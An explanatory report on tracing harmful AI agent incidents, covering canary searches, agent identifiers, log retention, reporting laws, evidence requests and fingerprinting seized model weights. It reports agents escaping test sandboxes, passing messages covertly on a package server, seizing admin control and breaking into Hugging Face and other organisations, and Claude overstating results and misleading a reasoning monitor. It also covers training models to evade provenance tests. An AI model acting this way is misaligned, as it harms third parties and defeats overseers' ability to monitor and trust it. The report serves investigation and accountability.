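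A correct match can still lead to the wrong person. In the Brazil and Colombia attacks, a search might have led only to the account of the proxy service that the attackers used. Investigators would have needed the proxy's records to find the customer. Suspending the account would probably have interrupted the attacks, but it could have cut off the proxy's other customers. Criminals can also use stolen accounts, and an honest operator's agent may cause harm after reading malicious instructions on a web page.

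An operator who spots a canary could try to mislead investigators by posting it where other people's agents will read it. Several innocent accounts would then match. The exact time should help rule out most of them, which is another reason to record it carefully. Chocron and colleagues haven't tested campaigns that spread their work across several accounts. They have also only approximated the case in which investigators must predict where an agent will go next.

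### Searching other people's conversations

A canary search starts with a piece of text and looks for whoever has seen it. American police already do something similar with reverse warrants, which require a company to identify everyone who searched for a phrase or was near a crime scene.

In the closest known case at an AI company, an undercover US Homeland Security agent was chatting with the suspected administrator of several child-abuse websites, who described some ChatGPT prompts and the replies. The government then obtained a warrant for OpenAI's data on whoever had entered the prompts, and OpenAI apparently complied. According to Gizmodo, the prompts seemed to have nothing to do with the alleged crimes, so they were useful to investigators only because they were distinctive.

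In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considers this warrant properly limited because a second account was very unlikely to contain the same prompt and the same long replies. A search that returns 14 candidates is harder to justify, since at least 13 of them have no connection to the case. It would also fit badly with OpenAI's (2025) policy, which requires legal requests to identify the accounts unambiguously.

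Searching for accounts by the prompts they entered could become routine. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that a company able to find one account from a prompt can presumably list every account that entered it. Geofence warrants, which are used to find out whose phones were in a certain area, grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States after it began complying with them. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

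In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that constitutional privacy protections cover this kind of location data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the court did not decide whether the geofence warrant in the case was specific enough and had sufficient grounds. Pfefferkorn had predicted that the ruling would not settle the matter for AI prompts, whichever way it went.

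Canaries add a risk that ordinary reverse warrants don't, because the authority chooses the text and where to put it. A government could hide a canary on an opposition party's website and ask hosts which customers' AI assistants had read the page. Registration and audits would do little to prevent this if the government controlled the registered authority. Hosts would need to ask what harm prompted each request, and refuse if there was none.

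The protocol allows a less intrusive response, in which the host suspends the account and tells the police only that it has done so. That may be all the duty officer needs on Monday morning. The police can apply for the customer's name later, with evidence that a judge can examine.

### Identifiers that agents carry openly

Investigators wouldn't need canaries if agents carried IDs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an agent's actions to its user, its developer and whoever deployed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, much as a registration number identifies one particular Boeing 747. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an ID could also connect sub-agents to the agent that divided a harmful task among them.

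Companies have begun to use a more limited version called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent's web requests carry a digital signature made with a private key. The signer publishes the matching public key, so any website can check where a request came from. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the technical details in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, which was still a draft in September 2026.

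The signature on an agent's requests usually identifies a platform rather than a person because, as Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains, the service running the agent signs them. Amazon's AgentCore lets each business customer sign separately, but Cloudflare notes that even this doesn't identify individual users. So a victim knows which platform to contact but still needs its help to identify the user. A valid signature also doesn't prove that AI was involved, because an ordinary script can use the same identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

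In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found that only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests at the end of 2025. Seven agents published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, and six made their traffic look like that of an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI.

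Adoption has grown in 2026. The security company CHEQ reports that Shopify announced in May that it was signing its agents' requests, and that Google started signing in June. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, AgentCore signs by default and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures, but the scheme is still niche on the open web.

A hostile operator has no reason to sign its agent's requests. The agent can use an ordinary browser, and a website can't turn away every unsigned visitor without also turning away people. A service that deals only with agents could require IDs, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests, but criminals might then steal them. Legitimate companies also leave their agents unidentified, so a missing signature isn't evidence of bad intent. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser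 didn't identify itself as an agent.

Open identifiers are most useful for accidents. If a price-monitoring agent gets stuck in a loop and sends a website millions of requests an hour, its operator may not know. If the agent signs its requests, the website can contact the right platform within minutes, without anyone searching other customers' conversations. But Web Bot Auth covers only web requests, so it would not help the pensioners, who were called by phone.

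## How complete are developers' logs, and when must they share them?

A host can search for a canary only in sessions it has kept. Investigators also need records detailed enough to explain the harm, and the developer or host must be willing or legally required to share them.

### Which records an agent incident requires

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into activity logs, documents about the system, and information about the tools the agent used. An activity log covers the inputs and outputs of every part of the agent, including any second model that checks the first model's work. The last column of the table shows roughly who has each record when an operator runs a commercial model in its own harness.

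| Record | What it helps to explain | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and user prompts | What the operator asked for | Host and operator |
| Web pages, emails and other material the agent read | Whether someone else's instructions diverted it | Host and operator |
| The model's written reasoning | What it overlooked or misunderstood | Host |
| The model's replies and tool requests | What it tried to do | Host and operator |
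| Times, session numbers, user identifiers and locations | Which session matches the victim's records | Host |
| Logs from the harness | What the software blocked, changed or carried out | Operator |
| Tool versions, permissions, errors and stored data | What each action did | Operator or the tool's supplier |
| Exact model version, settings and change logs | Whether an update caused the problem, and how to recreate it | Developer |

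A cooperative host can show investigators much of what an agent was told and what it attempted, but often not whether the attempts worked. If the operator is a criminal, investigators may have to seize a computer to get the harness and tool records.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025, to show how missing records limit an investigation. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders can tell from the public advisories that Copilot's filters failed, but not whether the model misclassified the email as its user's request or classified it correctly and followed it anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. They would also need the change logs to check that Microsoft's fix addressed the right problem.

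Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report should give the exact model version, the tools involved and a redacted log. The developer would keep the full records and share them with investigators on request rather than publish them. In severe cases, investigators may also need access to the same version of the model to recreate what happened.

### How long hosts keep their logs

Complete logs take up space and contain a lot of private information, so hosts delete most of them on a schedule. In August 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its rules. That year, the standard period for business customers who connected their own software was 30 days at OpenAI and 55 days at Google. Hosts often keep conversations in consumer apps for longer because users want to see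 their old chats, but a user can delete them. Companies change these terms often, so the duty officer should ask about them in the first call to a host.

If a host keeps logs for 30 days, an officer who calls on the day of a fraud has plenty of time to request them. But if a victim discovers an intrusion months later, the logs will probably be gone unless the host had already flagged the account.

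Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the host doesn't store their inputs and outputs unless the law requires it. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. But if a customer with such a contract runs the agent that phones the pensioners, the host can't search yesterday's sessions, and only the customer would have a full record of those calls. The host may still have billing records showing when the account was busy, and it can check new sessions as they happen.

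OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero-retention contracts only to customers they approve. Ezell and colleagues recommend strict eligibility rules, which should keep out some of the people who want these contracts for bad reasons. They also suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money, even if no one has reported a problem.

A court can order a developer to keep logs it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, the judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep its output logs. The order stayed in force until late September, but it didn't cover customers with zero-retention contracts.

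### How well developers find their own incidents

Developers can have a record of an incident without knowing it. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, the company had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

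The three incidents involved six of the runs, or about one in 23,500. Claude's instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

Anthropic notified the three victims on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected the activity. It also says the affected organisations in general had not detected it, but gives no details about the third victim.

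One outside system did react when Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 computers, including one belonging to a security company whose systems Claude went on to enter. The removal limited the damage, but it didn't lead anyone to Anthropic.

The first search also missed an incident, because the AI agent that Anthropic used to choose which transcripts to scan overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. Staff found those runs in August only because they were gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, the evaluation organisation that also examined OpenAI's agents. The runs included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

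That incident was about seven months old. If a customer's agent had done the same thing in January under the 30-day default, and no monitor had flagged it, the transcript would have been deleted long before August.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

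The second search recovered all four known cases, which is reassuring. However, any transcript that the first pass wrongly rejected never reached the second pass, and the reviewer was from the same model family as the agents it was checking. Anthropic was also looking for a particular kind of event, and its definition could exclude less serious ones.

A month later, Anthropic disclosed some of these in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server it shouldn't have, submitted sensitive forms or got around limits on what it could read. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins, and it notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

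According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police. On 18 July, the model was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police site about unsolved murders. It filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about one of them.

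The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been since July, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it. Fortune doesn't say when Anthropic found the tip, so the company may have been slow to find it, slow to report it, or both.

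OpenAI's problem before the Hugging Face intrusion was different, because its staff saw several warnings while there was still time to act. OpenAI describes a sequence that began two months earlier:

- By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission and were leaving messages for one another on Artifactory, the server that supplied them with software packages. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.
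- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the server both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the server unavailable, responders found that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July.

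On 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The staff who handled the June alert had identified the message board correctly, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood what it meant.

OpenAI's agents had also used leaked Hugging Face credentials in May, in one case to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion. But if an official had asked on 16 July whether OpenAI's agents had ever used someone else's Hugging Face account, the truthful answer would have been yes.

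### Misuse that developers caught first

Developers have had more success detecting misuse by some customers. In September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over about ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts and notified victims. In November, Anthropic reported that the group had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases.

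The difference probably comes from what each company was watching for. A customer who asks for help breaking into a chemical company stands out, and a host has monitors looking for such requests. In a hacking test, every agent is trying to break into something, so a real break-in looks like a success unless somebody checks where the target is. Developers also switch off many safeguards in these tests to measure what a model can do. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents.

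Success stories also don't show how often a developer fails to detect misuse. Anthropic can count only the groups it caught, and nobody has published a test in which outsiders ran known attacks through a host and counted how many the host noticed.

Security researchers also criticized the November report because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as host names, network addresses or samples of the attackers' software. Without these, other companies couldn't check whether the group had attacked them, and outsiders couldn't compare the campaign with those of known groups. Readers had to rely on Anthropic's word that the campaign had happened as described and that China was behind it.

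Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting the victims or an investigation, and it gave information to the authorities and the organisations affected. But its logs alone weren't enough to confirm which break-ins were real. Anthropic reported that Claude had sometimes overstated its results, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work.

### When the suspect keeps the record

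Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) write in *HANSARD* that "the record is produced by the suspects". The suspects are AI agents that write the explanations investigators later read, and people who control part of the logging system and could delete or invent entries. The same concern applies when a company investigates its own model.

A log can mislead investigators even when no one has tampered with it, as Anthropic's incidents show. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the model, partly because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. In September, after further tests that included rerunning parts of the incidents, the company concluded that Claude had read the evidence selectively and acted recklessly. It acknowledged that it should have been slower to assume that Claude believed what it wrote. A government that relied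 on the July account would have had the wrong explanation for six weeks.

When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, one that reads the model's reasoning made much the same mistake. It missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

Sardianos and colleagues therefore treat an agent's account of its reasons as something to explain, never as evidence of a cause. They propose that separate programs, called witnesses, record five kinds of event: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and handoffs of tasks to other agents. Almost everything an agent does involves at least one of these events.

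The witnesses protect the record in several steps:

1. Each witness runs outside the agents' control, on protected hardware that holds the key it signs with.
2. It numbers its entries in order. If entry 4,117 follows entry 4,115, someone has removed one, and an alarm can go off at once.
3. It adds to each entry a checksum of the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain.
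4. It regularly publishes a short checksum of the whole log in a public register that accepts additions but not changes.

Nobody can work out what a log says from its published checksum, so the company can keep the log private until a court demands it. Companies could also keep the checksums for years after deleting the conversations. An investigator who found a copy of a conversation on a suspect's laptop could then prove it was genuine, but nobody could recover a deleted conversation from its checksum alone.

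A company that runs the agents, the servers and the witnesses could still falsify all the records from the start. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can prevent this inside one organisation. They want witnesses at several organisations, such as the model's host, the operator and the supplier of a tool, so that a false entry in one log would conflict with the others. They also limit what investigators may conclude from each kind of evidence.

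| Level | What investigators have | What they may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on an ordinary log | Only a hypothesis |
| E1 | One witness's sealed log, with proof that nothing is altered or missing | What the log records |
| E2 | The same, plus replays showing that the harm depended on a particular act | What caused the harm |
| E3 | The same, plus independent witnesses at other organisations | Which person or organisation was behind it |

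Nobody can raise the level afterwards, because the witnesses must be in place before the incident. By these rules, the attribution of the Hugging Face intrusion would stay at E0. That seems too strict, because Hugging Face and OpenAI held separate records that matched, and OpenAI accepted responsibility against its own interest. In a case like this, a duty officer who waited for E3 would never alert anyone. The levels make more sense for a court, or for a government considering a public accusation.

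*HANSARD* also addresses incidents in which many agents share the work. If any one of them could have been replaced by another, removing it wouldn't have prevented the harm, so by the usual counterfactual test no single agent caused it. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this trick attribution laundering. They measure it by replaying the incident with agents removed:

ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A)

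Here v(A) is how much the probability of harm falls when investigators remove all the agents, and v({a}) is how much it falls when they remove only agent a. Suppose two agents both know how to steal a file, and either would do it if the other were gone. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both prevents the theft, so ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If one agent finds the password and only the other can use it, removing either prevents the theft, so ρ = (1 − 2)/1 = −1. When ρ is near 1, investigators should look at the group and whoever set it up. In the attack on Hugging Face, ρ would probably have been high because roughly 700 agents were sharing methods.

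Sardianos and colleagues have designed this system but haven't built it. They don't know what resources it would need at a busy host, and replays may be impossible if the developer has changed the model. A witness also misses anything that happens through a channel it doesn't cover. OpenAI's agents left their messages on a server meant for software packages. A witness for tool calls would probably have recorded the requests to that server, but a witness for messages might have missed them.

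### Letting outsiders read the transcripts

For now, independent checking depends on developers inviting outside reviewers, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research. CrowdStrike also checked OpenAI's findings, working as an expert for the company's outside lawyers. American companies often arrange breach investigations this way, partly because it can help keep the findings out of later lawsuits.

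METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the six-day review at OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for things that Anthropic hasn't reported. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so anyone can check its interpretation of that incident.

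Both developers had already announced their incidents before these reviews began. An invited review can correct a company's account of an incident, and preparing for the review can uncover another incident. But an invited review can't help when a developer doesn't know it is involved or would rather keep the incident secret.

### What American states require developers to report

Three states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out, all three define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

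- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

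California's law has applied since January 2026. A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York's law allows 72 hours but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

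Arnold and Llerena doubt that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody was hurt and the losses were limited, so only the fourth category of reportable incident could apply, and they are unsure whether the intrusion met each of its conditions. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may just have used every available means to complete a task, which isn't obviously deception. The condition about the test's purpose was arguably met, because the test wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because an intrusion with no injuries is far less severe than an event with mass casualties.

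They were writing in July, and later evidence strengthens the case for reporting. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents disguised some of their commands, which makes deception more plausible, although disguising commands to get past Hugging Face's defences wouldn't count as deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI has since called the agents' abilities a "critical shift in the security landscape". California's definition of catastrophic risk also mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A regulator could now reasonably argue that the incident qualified for reporting, though a company's lawyers could still reasonably dispute that.

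Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that the duty to report applies only once a developer knows that an incident involved deception or greater risk, which it often can't tell until somebody has investigated. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if no one has been harmed. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, so that officials can ask how the developer detected the incident, whether there were earlier warnings and whether any harm is continuing. OpenAI voluntarily answered several of these questions in August.

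Even a much broader law wouldn't have required OpenAI to disclose before 20 July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI hadn't discovered it by then.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for advanced general-purpose models and for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring or critical infrastructure.

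Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A serious incident is one that leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

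A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for this. A company should send a first report within two days of learning that its model may have disrupted critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company should keep its records of an incident for at least five years.

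The Hugging Face intrusion fits the EU's rules better than California's because the code explicitly mentions cybersecurity breaches. It is less clear how the EU's rules apply to a prototype like the one that led the attack, since the act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market.

The EU AI Act requires systems for sensitive uses, which it calls high-risk, to be able to record events automatically. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short, because intruders can go undetected for a long time and lawsuits take years.

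The provider must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The second requirement would have helped the regulator in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, who found that the provider had already updated the model. But these high-risk rules aren't in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even once they apply, they won't cover an ordinary agent making phone calls.

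### How an officer can obtain the records

Reporting laws cover incidents that developers know about. An officer who wants a host to save and disclose particular sessions must use the law on electronic evidence.

In the United States, the main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Congress wrote it for email and remote data storage, and it isn't fully settled how it applies to AI models, a question Pfefferkorn examines in her article on hosted models. If it does apply, investigators have three main options:

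- A preservation request obliges the host to keep existing records for 90 days, and investigators can renew it once for another 90. It needs no judge, so an officer can send one on the first morning. It doesn't oblige the host to disclose anything or to record future sessions.
- In an emergency, a host may hand over records voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. It may also refuse.
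- A warrant compels the host to disclose the content of conversations. Investigators must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. They can get basic details, such as a customer's name and payment method, with a subpoena.

The fake-grandchild scam would probably not justify an emergency disclosure, because it threatens people's money and not their lives. The officer should immediately send preservation requests to the likely hosts, then apply for a warrant. A preservation request usually identifies an account, but the officer doesn't yet know which account was used. A host may reasonably refuse to preserve every user's conversations, so the request should at least specify when the calls took place and what the pensioners said.

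An attack on a hospital could meet the emergency standard, and so could the ricin plot in India, if an American company had hosted the model. Otherwise, a foreign officer may need a formal request between governments, which often takes months. Britain and Australia have agreements that let their authorities send some orders directly to American companies.

The EU has had a faster procedure since August 2026. In a criminal case, an authority in one member state can order a service provider in another to preserve data for 60 days, or to produce it within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Emergencies include imminent threats to people or to critical infrastructure. The rules cover services that store or process data for their users, which probably includes many AI hosts, though courts have had little time to rule on this.

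OpenAI's July records were legally simpler to share because the agents were the company's own, so there was no customer whose privacy the law protected. OpenAI could have shown the transcripts to Hugging Face or the FBI as soon as it understood what they were.

### Why disclosure needs limits

Transcripts can contain medical questions, business secrets and working methods for breaking into a company. Anthropic declined to name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Officials who receive transcripts must also protect them, and a government office holding those from every serious intrusion would be an attractive target for attackers.

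Arnold and Llerena want confidentiality rules to cover intellectual property as well. They also worry that a company could avoid trouble by assessing less if it must report only what its risk assessments uncover and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments. Anthropic's search illustrates the danger. No victim is known to have noticed the incidents, so the company might have escaped criticism by not looking. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and setting minimum requirements so that careless companies don't gain an advantage.

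Demanding a full report can also take engineers away from stopping the harm. In urgent cases, Arnold and Llerena would accept a bare notice first and a detailed account after the incident ends. They prefer periodic reports for less urgent cases and think many events like the Hugging Face intrusion could wait.

That may be right for explaining an intrusion after the agents have gone, but it doesn't suit attribution while the victim still doesn't know whose agents they were. In those hours, it would be enough for the host to give a short answer, like the one the canary protocol allows, confirming that it has found and suspended the account and saved the logs.

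Secrecy can also keep information from officials who could use it. Some state laws restrict what agencies may do with the assessments that companies submit about internal use of their models. Arnold and Llerena find this hard to justify, because those assessments may contain the first signs of a national security problem, which a state agency can do little to address. The EU's AI Act allows confidential exchanges with countries that have signed an agreement, so the AI Office could warn the US government if such an agreement were in place.

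## What can be traced when the model runs on someone's own machines?

Canary searches, preservation requests and warrants for transcripts all depend on a company that hosts the model. If the people behind the fake grandchildren downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, no company has their transcripts or an account to suspend. The model's developer may never learn that these users exist, and it can't recall their copy, just as ThreatBook couldn't recall the copies of CyberStrikeAI.

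Responders may also have no other copy of the model to examine. Operators fine-tune models (train them further on their own data), merge several into one, or compress them by storing each number less precisely. The modified model may exist on a single computer, and the original model's developer has never seen it.

Hosts also learn about attackers in general from their own records. For example, Anthropic found that its highest-risk users stood out by the techniques they asked Claude for, not by the platform they used. Nobody can do that kind of study on models that people run privately.

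### Renting a model or renting a machine

Many hosting companies rent out access to open-weight models, so someone using one isn't necessarily running it on their own machines. The malware LAMEHUG, for example, used Qwen2.5 through Hugging Face. In such cases there is an account and the host can search its logs, but responders have to contact the host rather than the developer.

| How the operator uses the model | Who has the prompts and replies | Who can identify the customer | Who can switch it off |
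|---|---|---|---|
| Through a hosting company's service | The host, if it keeps logs | The host | The host |
| As a private copy on rented computers | Usually only the operator | The computing provider | The computing provider, until the operator rents elsewhere |
| As a private copy on the operator's own computers | Only the operator | Nobody directly | Whoever seizes the computers |

When responders learn that an attacker used DeepSeek, they should find out whose servers it ran on. The attacker's settings often show this, because they contain the address where the harness sends its prompts.

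### Comparing seized weights with known models

If police seize the computers, they get the model, which investigators rarely get from a commercial developer. They may also find prompts and logs, which are better evidence than the model of what the operator did.

The quickest way to identify the model is to compare the file's checksum with those of published models, but this fails if the operator has changed even one number in the file. Tools such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), also inspect the file's metadata, how the model splits text into tokens, and fingerprints derived from the weights.

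Investigators can also compare how two models process the same text. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, present a test of this kind called TrFP. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, the hidden state. TrFP measures the size of these updates:

1. Investigators choose 200 short texts, keep them secret and run them through both models.
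2. They record the hidden state before and after each layer.
3. They calculate how strongly the layer changed it: ρ = ‖h₂ − h₁‖ / ‖h₁‖, where h₁ is the state before the layer, h₂ is the state after it, and the bars stand for a vector's length. They also note how much ρ differs from its value at the previous layer, and how far the state has moved since the start.
4. At each layer, they subtract the average over all 200 texts. This leaves the model's particular reaction to each text.
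5. They compare the two sets of results layer by layer and average them into a similarity score between −1 and 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as related.

In a test on 56 models, TrFP correctly sorted all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs. The models come from only seven families, so the result is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests. Scores stayed high even after heavy modification. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, scored 0.999 against Llama 2.

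At the same threshold, three older tests that compare the hidden states themselves wrongly classified between 71% and 100% of the unrelated pairs as related. Tang and colleagues found that separately trained models represent text in similar ways, probably because they learn from similar data. One of the older tests rated a small Qwen3 model as closer to a separately trained Qwen2.5 model than to its own instruction-tuned version. A laboratory that still uses such a test could easily name the wrong model.

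Test results for merged models are harder to interpret. A Japanese model merged from three others scored about 0.8 against each of them on TrFP. But all three descend from Mistral 7B, so the test may have detected only their shared ancestry.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares two models' weights without running either model. Its method multiplies together the weight matrices within each layer, removes the part of the result that all trained models of this type share, and measures how well the remainders match. Llama 2 scored 0.995 and 0.996 against two lightly modified descendants and 0.336 against Code Llama. Seven independent models with the same architecture scored no more than 0.0004.

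This gap is very convincing, but the formal guarantee is much weaker, and an expert witness should expect a question about that. The test calls two models related if their score beats those of all the independent models. With seven independent models, the guarantee is only that the test would wrongly call an unrelated model related at most one time in eight.

Thakur and Khoury's score also doesn't show which of two related models came first. It is close to zero (0.002) for a model distilled from scratch, which inherits no weights from its teacher, whereas text classifiers such as ATLAS tend to identify the teacher. The two methods can therefore identify the same model differently, and both can be right.

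### Attacks on these tests

An operator can rearrange and rescale a model's weights without changing what the model computes. This makes a simple comparison of weights unreliable, but it doesn't affect Thakur and Khoury's score.

A more determined operator can train the model to look unrelated. Tang and colleagues tried this on two small models, assuming that the attacker knew how TrFP worked but not which texts the investigators would use. The attack succeeded completely on the attacker's own texts. On the investigators' secret texts, the score stayed above 0.5, and stronger attacks mostly just damaged the model. Investigators may have to reveal their texts in court, so a forensic laboratory would need several sets.

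Thakur and Khoury's results are less comforting. In an attack on a small test network, pushing the score down to the threshold reduced the network's performance by only about 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. A criminal might accept the first loss and perhaps the second. Nobody knows yet whether the losses would be similar for a large language model.

If the operator started from a model that isn't in the laboratory's collection, investigators may still be able to name the developer. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares models by how the overall size of their weights rises and falls from layer to layer. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, this method was much better than earlier ones at distinguishing pairs from the same series, but of different sizes, from pairs with independent origins.

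### When investigators can only ask questions

Investigators can sometimes query a privately run model even though they can't get its weights, for example when the operator has left it open to the internet. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) identifies a model's ancestor by the mistakes the two share. The name comes from manuscript studies, where scholars use shared variants to work out which copy descends from which.

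1. Investigators put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to a known model, showing the four options in four different orders.
2. They keep questions that the model confidently gets wrong in the same way whatever the order, and on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake.
3. They put the best 40 to the suspect model in all four orders, which gives 160 answers.
4. They count how many of the 160 match the known model's answers. The higher the share, the stronger the evidence that the two are related.

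In one example, a suspect model descended from the known model matched its answers on 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated model matched on 10, about as many as guessing among four options would produce.

Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that falsely matched 1% of the unrelated pairs. That's a good result for a test that needs only a model's answers, but a laboratory that compared a suspect model with 100 unrelated models should expect about one false match. Changes to the system prompt and other settings reduced accuracy only slightly. The test assumes that the operator isn't trying to evade it. Its questions come from a well-known public collection, so an operator could train a model to answer them differently.

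It also wouldn't help much with the phone calls. An agent posing as somebody's grandson is unlikely to sit through 160 exam questions.

A more exact test is possible with the developer's record of the order in which it shuffled its training data. Models remember texts they saw late in training slightly better than those they saw early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model's memory follows that order. An unrelated model would match a random order only by chance, and investigators can calculate the probability of such a match. It was at most about one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested. Few developers publish the order of their training data, so investigators would usually need the developer's help.

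### Fingerprints planted before release

A developer can make a model easier to identify by planting a fingerprint in it before release. The fingerprint is usually a secret question and answer, but some schemes instead add a faint pattern of noise to the weights, which investigators can look for in a seized file.

Early planted answers were fragile. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning on ordinary data erased one older scheme and made another unreliable, and that merging the model with a second one quickly removed both. KinGuard's fingerprint lasted better. It is a body of knowledge that the model absorbs in training rather than a single memorised reply. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also found that most of its fingerprints survived compression and fine-tuning.

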